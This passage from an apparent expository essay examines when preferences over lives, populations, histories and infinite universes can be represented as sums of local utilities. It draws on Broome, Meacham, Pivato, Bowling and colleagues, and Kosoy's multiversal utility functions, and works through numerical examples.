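Caring about the shape of a life is harder to fit into a sum. Suppose someone scores each year of a life, adds up the scores, and subtracts the size of every fall from one year to the next. They value an improving life of 2, 4, 6 at 12 and a declining life of 6, 4, 2 at 12 − 4 = 8. That preference alone is compatible with a sum that gives later years more weight. But compare two ways of spending the second and third years:

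| | Then 4, 5 | Then 6, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First year 2 | 11 | 12 − 2 = 10 |
| First year 6 | 15 − 2 = 13 | 16 − 2 = 14 |

The better way to spend the last two years depends on the first, so no sum over years can represent this ranking. A sum over pairs of neighbouring years can represent it, because each fall is from one year to the next.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), by Michael Bowling and colleagues, asks a similar question about an agent's histories, which are sequences of steps: when do preferences over histories amount to maximizing a sum of rewards, one for each step? Bowling and colleagues assume that the agent maximizes expected utility and add one condition. Let s be a first step and let A and B be two ways of continuing. For some number γ between 0 and 1, which may depend on s, the agent must be indifferent between two lotteries:

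- s followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise B alone
- s followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise A alone.

Setting the expected utilities equal gives U(sA) − U(sB) = γ(U(A) − U(B)). Putting s first therefore multiplies the difference in utility between any two continuations by γ, so we can write U(sA) = r(s) + γU(A), where r(s) is the reward for the step.

If γ depends on what happens in each step, the result isn't a sum of local utilities. Suppose γ is 1 after one possible first step and 0.5 after another. A second step with a reward of 2 then adds 2 in the first case and 1 in the second. If γ is constant, we get the discounted sum again.

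### Long lives and short ones

A sum over times also ignores which moments belong to the same person. In *The value of living longer*, Broome compares two countries that each have exactly two people alive at any time, all equally well off, but people in one country live twice as long as people in the other. The countries are alike at every moment, so a sum over moments values them equally. Broome thinks the country with longer lives is better, and that we can see how long a life is only by looking at several moments together.

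One could reply that longevity has no value beyond the good moments it contains, so replacing a person with someone equally happy loses nothing. Broome calls this view separatism and finds it implausible, but he doesn't claim to refute it.

Another reply spreads the value of longevity over the moments of a life, perhaps by counting a long life expectancy as part of a person's health at each moment. Broome points out that we can always divide a total among parts once we know it. We could even divide the value of biodiversity among people and call each share part of someone's wellbeing. Such a division helps us calculate an unknown total only if we have an independent reason to think that the value belongs to those parts. Broome doubts that we have such a reason for longevity.

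He thinks it more plausible to value each life first and then combine those values, because he holds that the value of a population depends only on how well off each person is. That principle is also compatible with judging a population by its worst-off member or multiplying the values of the lives, so it doesn't imply that the values should be added.

### When the number of people varies

With a fixed population, adding a constant to everyone's local utility changes every total by the same amount. Meacham gives an example in *Too Much of a Good Thing* where this fails because the outcomes have different populations. One outcome contains a single person with utility 3, and the other contains two people with utility 1 each, so the first has the higher total. Adding 10 to each person's utility raises the first total by 10, to 13, and the second by 20, to 22, so the second outcome now has the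 higher total.

*Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products* (Pivato 2011) allows a treatment in which the constants are harmless again. Every possible person is a component, and not existing is a local property with its own local utility. Adding 10 to all of a component's local utilities, including the one for not existing, leaves the ranking unchanged. Meacham's example adds 10 only to the local utilities of lives, which makes every life worth 10 more compared with not existing.

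So the number that matters is the neutral level, the wellbeing at which a life has the same local utility as not existing. If the neutral level is c and local utility rises one for one with wellbeing, the value of a population is the sum of w_i − c over everyone who exists, where w_i is a person's wellbeing. Suppose there are two people at 10, and we can add a third at 4:

| | Two people at 10 | With a third person at 4 |
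|---|---|---|
| Sum, neutral level 0 | 20 | 24 |
| Sum, neutral level 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Average | 10 | 8 |

Adding this person makes things worse under the rules in both the second and third rows, but for different reasons. If the first two people were at 2 instead of 10, adding someone at 4 would raise the average from 2 to about 2.67, while the sum with a neutral level of 5 would still fall by 1. The average is a sum with equal weights when the number of people is fixed, but it isn't a sum when the number varies, because the value of adding a life then depends on how well off everyone else is. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, the value of a birth today depends partly on how well off people were thousands of years ago.

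In *Weighing Lives* (2004), Broome argues against the common view that adding someone with a reasonably good life makes the world neither better nor worse, across a wide range of wellbeing. Suppose adding a person at wellbeing level 4 is exactly as good as not adding them, and so is adding them at level 6. Then it is equally good for them to live at 4 or at 6, which can't be right, because they are better off at 6 and nobody else is affected. So at most one level can be neutral in this sense. Broome concludes that there is a single neutral level, though its exact position may be vague, and that we should add up the amounts by which lives exceed it.

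A neutral level of 0 and a higher one both have uncomfortable results. With a neutral level of 0, a population of 1,001 people at 1 is better than ten people at 100, which Derek Parfit called a repugnant conclusion. A neutral level of 5 avoids this, since the 1,001 people then contribute −4,004. But adding one person at −10 then changes the total by −15, while adding ten people at 3 changes it by −20, so creating the one miserable person is better, according to the sum, than creating the ten.

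We can't determine c by comparing outcomes that contain the same people, because c cancels. It is like the free number in Kosoy's example with two copies, except that we can learn c by comparing populations of different sizes, if we are willing to.

Local utility doesn't have to rise in proportion to wellbeing. Tarsney and Wilkinson note in *Longtermism in an Infinite World* that additive theories include prioritarian ones, which give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. If a person's local utility is the square root of their wellbeing, raising their wellbeing from 0 to 1 adds as much utility as raising it from 1 to 4.

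### Infinite totals and finite differences

Meacham argues that we have to take infinite populations seriously. On many physical theories, conscious beings have a tiny chance of forming in any reasonably large region of space, and many cosmological theories suggest that time never ends. Together they imply infinitely many lives, so an agent who gives these theories any probability has to consider such outcomes.

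Suppose infinitely many babies each have a utility of 2, and stealing one baby's sweets would reduce that baby's utility to 1. The total is infinite either way, so we can't show that the theft makes things worse by comparing totals. Meacham instead subtracts the utilities baby by baby. The differences are 1, 0, 0, 0, ..., which add up to 1 in favour of leaving the sweets alone.

Pivato proves that a large class of preferences can be represented by sums of local utilities. The result holds if an agent can compare any two outcomes that differ at finitely many components, the agent's preferences are separable, and exchanging the local properties of finitely many components always gives an equally good outcome. Then there is one local utility function u for all components, such that for any two such outcomes x and y, x is at least as good as y exactly when the sum of u(x_i) − u(y_i) over the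 components where they differ is zero or more.

Unlike Debreu's theorem, this doesn't require continuity or a connected range of options. Because the supply of interchangeable components is endless, we can measure one improvement by counting copies of another. If raising one person from poor to rich is exactly as good as raising three people from poor to comfortable, the first improvement must be worth three times as much as the second. If no number of small improvements outweighs a certain large one, u still exists, but its values can't be ordinary real numbers.

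For such preferences, we can use the sum to work out how much better or worse an unlisted outcome is than a listed one, even though neither has a finite total.

Meacham handles uncertainty in a similar way, by averaging each component's value over the possible outcomes before subtracting. Suppose we can either give everyone a utility of 2 for certain or take a gamble that gives everyone 3 with probability 1/3 and everyone 1 with probability 2/3. Each person's expected utility under the gamble is 5/3, so each is worse off by 1/3 and we should refuse the gamble.

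### Outcomes that differ in infinitely many places

If infinitely many people each have 2 in one outcome and 1 in another, the first outcome is better by 1 for each of them. Vallentyne and Kagan (1997) judged the first outcome better overall, and Lauwers and Vallentyne derive judgements of this kind from simpler ones in *Infinite Utilitarianism* (2004). They start with everyone at 0. Raising one person to 1 is an improvement because it raises the total from 0 to 1. Then raising everyone else to 1 harms nobody, so the result is at least as good. Everyone at 1 is therefore better than everyone at 0.

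Going from 1 to 2 needs another premise, because the totals are now infinite. Lauwers and Vallentyne assume that adding the same amounts at the same places to both outcomes never changes their ranking. Then only the differences between the outcomes matter, and these are the same as before.

The trouble starts when infinitely many differences favor each option. In another of Meacham's examples, infinitely many babies have utilities of 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, and so on, and we could instead give every baby 0. Added in this order, the differences come to ln 2, about 0.69, so leaving things alone looks better. If we repeatedly add one positive term and then five negative ones, the same differences come to about −0.11, so giving every baby 0 looks better. (Meacham gives this figure for four negative terms at a time, but that order gives exactly 0.) He sees no reason to prefer one order of babies to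 another, so he condemns an act only if the sum of differences goes against it in every order, and here he permits both acts.

Merging components can change this verdict, although it never changes a finite total. If we treat the first and second babies as one component, the third and fourth as another, and so on, the differences are 1/2, 1/12, 1/30, ..., which are all positive and add up to 0.69 in any order. Meacham notes that his rule would then require us to leave things alone. But if we instead group each odd-numbered baby with five even-numbered ones, the sum is −0.11 in any order, and the rule would require the opposite.

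The ranking of two acts can also reverse depending on whether the universe is divided by people or by times. Cain (1995), in *Infinite utility*, objected to the proposal that one act is better than another if its running total is ahead from some time onwards. He showed that an act can always be ahead and yet be worse for every individual. Suppose each person n gains 2 on day n and loses 3 on day 2n. After four days, four people have gained 2 and two have lost 3, so the running total is 8 − 6 = 2. The running total is always positive and grows without limit, but everyone ends up worse off by 1. Lauwers and Vallentyne conclude that one has to decide which components are basic before applying principles of this kind.

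Some philosophers get an order from the layout of space and time. Meacham describes a method from Frank Arntzenius that compares two acts within a finite region and then keeps enlarging the region. Suppose the babies stand in an endless row, numbered by the integers. One act gives 9 to every baby with a positive number and 0 to the rest, while the other gives 1 to everybody. A region centred on baby 1 that contains i positive babies contains i − 1 others, so the first act leads by 8i − (i − 1) = 7i + 1. If the positive babies get only 1.1, the first act's lead is 1 − 0.9i, which is negative from i = 2 onwards. These results match the natural idea that the two halves of the row are equally large.

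Meacham's rule permits both acts in both versions, because some orders favour one act and some favour the other. He accepts that this may seem too undecided. But Arntzenius's answer depends on where the babies are. If we moved them so that each positive baby had ten others next to it, the first act would come out worse even when it gives 9, since each group of eleven would contribute 8 − 10 = −2.

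We might hope that a good ranking would ignore positions altogether. That is possible for finitely many exchanges, as Pivato assumes, but not for infinitely many. An example like one in Vallentyne (2001), in *Infinite time*, has these two series:

- 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...
- 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...

They differ only in the first place, where the upper series is better by 1. But each contains infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can rearrange either into the other. An agent who treats all rearrangements as equally good has to give up the judgement that an improvement at one place, with no loss anywhere, makes things better.

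Pivato extends his ranking to outcomes that differ in infinitely many places by allowing infinite and infinitely small numbers as totals. With a further continuity condition, the resulting sums rank every pair of outcomes. Meacham doubts that anyone can assign such numbers without making arbitrary recommendations. Complete rankings that respect both improvements and finite exchanges exist, but Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured that nobody can explicitly describe one. Lauwers and Vallentyne mention this conjecture, and William Zame and Luc Lauwers later proved versions of it.

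### Utility over all possible universes

Months before the exchange with Steiner, Kosoy tried in the LessWrong post *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* to define utility functions for every mathematically possible universe. A universe in this framework is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. The agent calculates its expected utility with the Solomonoff measure, a probability distribution that gives more weight to sequences short computer programs can produce.

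Kosoy's main example is an agent that wants gliders. These are small moving patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent counts the gliders at each time t in the region it can influence, multiplies the count by β^t for some β below 1, and sums over all t. The region grows roughly as t², but β^t shrinks faster, so the sum is finite.

To assign values to other universes, Kosoy uses a fixed code that translates every binary sequence into a history of the grid, including histories that break the rules. The agent counts gliders where the cells obey the rules and subtracts a penalty for cells that don't.

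This utility function is a discounted sum over time, but not a sum over single cells, because a glider takes up several cells and whether a cell obeys the rules depends on its neighbours a moment earlier. Each term therefore depends on a small group of cells, as in the grouped sums for neighbouring days. Each term may still depend on many binary digits. In a reply to a commenter, Kosoy mentions a code that calculates the state of each cell from all the digits up to some point, so changing one early digit changes every later cell.

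The general definition in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* requires only that utility is bounded and upper semicontinuous, so utility doesn't have to be a sum. Upper semicontinuity means that if a series of universes comes to match a given universe for longer and longer stretches from the start, their utilities can't stay above its utility by some fixed amount. This rules out a utility function that gives 1 for pressing a button at any time and 0 for never pressing it. An agent with that function could put off pressing for ever, because waiting one more day before pressing never lowers its utility. Steiner's game, with a reward of 1 if the first two digits differ, meets both conditions, although its reward can't be written as a sum over digits.

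If a bounded utility function is a sum over digits, the order of adding can't matter, because the sizes of the digits' contributions, ignoring signs, can't add up to more than the gap between the highest and lowest utilities. So for any positive amount, all but finitely many digits must contribute less than that amount. The agent therefore can't treat infinitely many places alike, unlike Pivato's agent, which does.

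The expected utility is still a weighted sum over universes, whatever form the utility of each universe takes. If we cut off the beginning of a sequence, the rest is another possible universe in this sum, where the distant future of the original sequence comes early. An agent that discounts steeply within each universe will therefore still care about events that come late in some of them.

In the comments, Kosoy defended a penalty for distant places, saying that without one, Boltzmann brains (minds that form by chance) would dominate the agent's utility. A commenter accepted that the agent needs some penalty, but questioned why it should care more about a moment that happens to have a short description than about others of roughly the same age. Kosoy replied that we can think of other processes as simulating each universe many times, and that more of these simulations contain the parts that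 are easy to locate. The commenter asked how we know that reality is like this.

In the same discussion, Kosoy conceded that only the product of the utility function and the measure may be meaningful. A program's length depends on the programming language, so changing the language changes the universes' weights. But we can also keep the old weights and treat the change as a change in utility, just as the agent's bets on exchange rates fitted one set of probabilities in dollars and another in yen.
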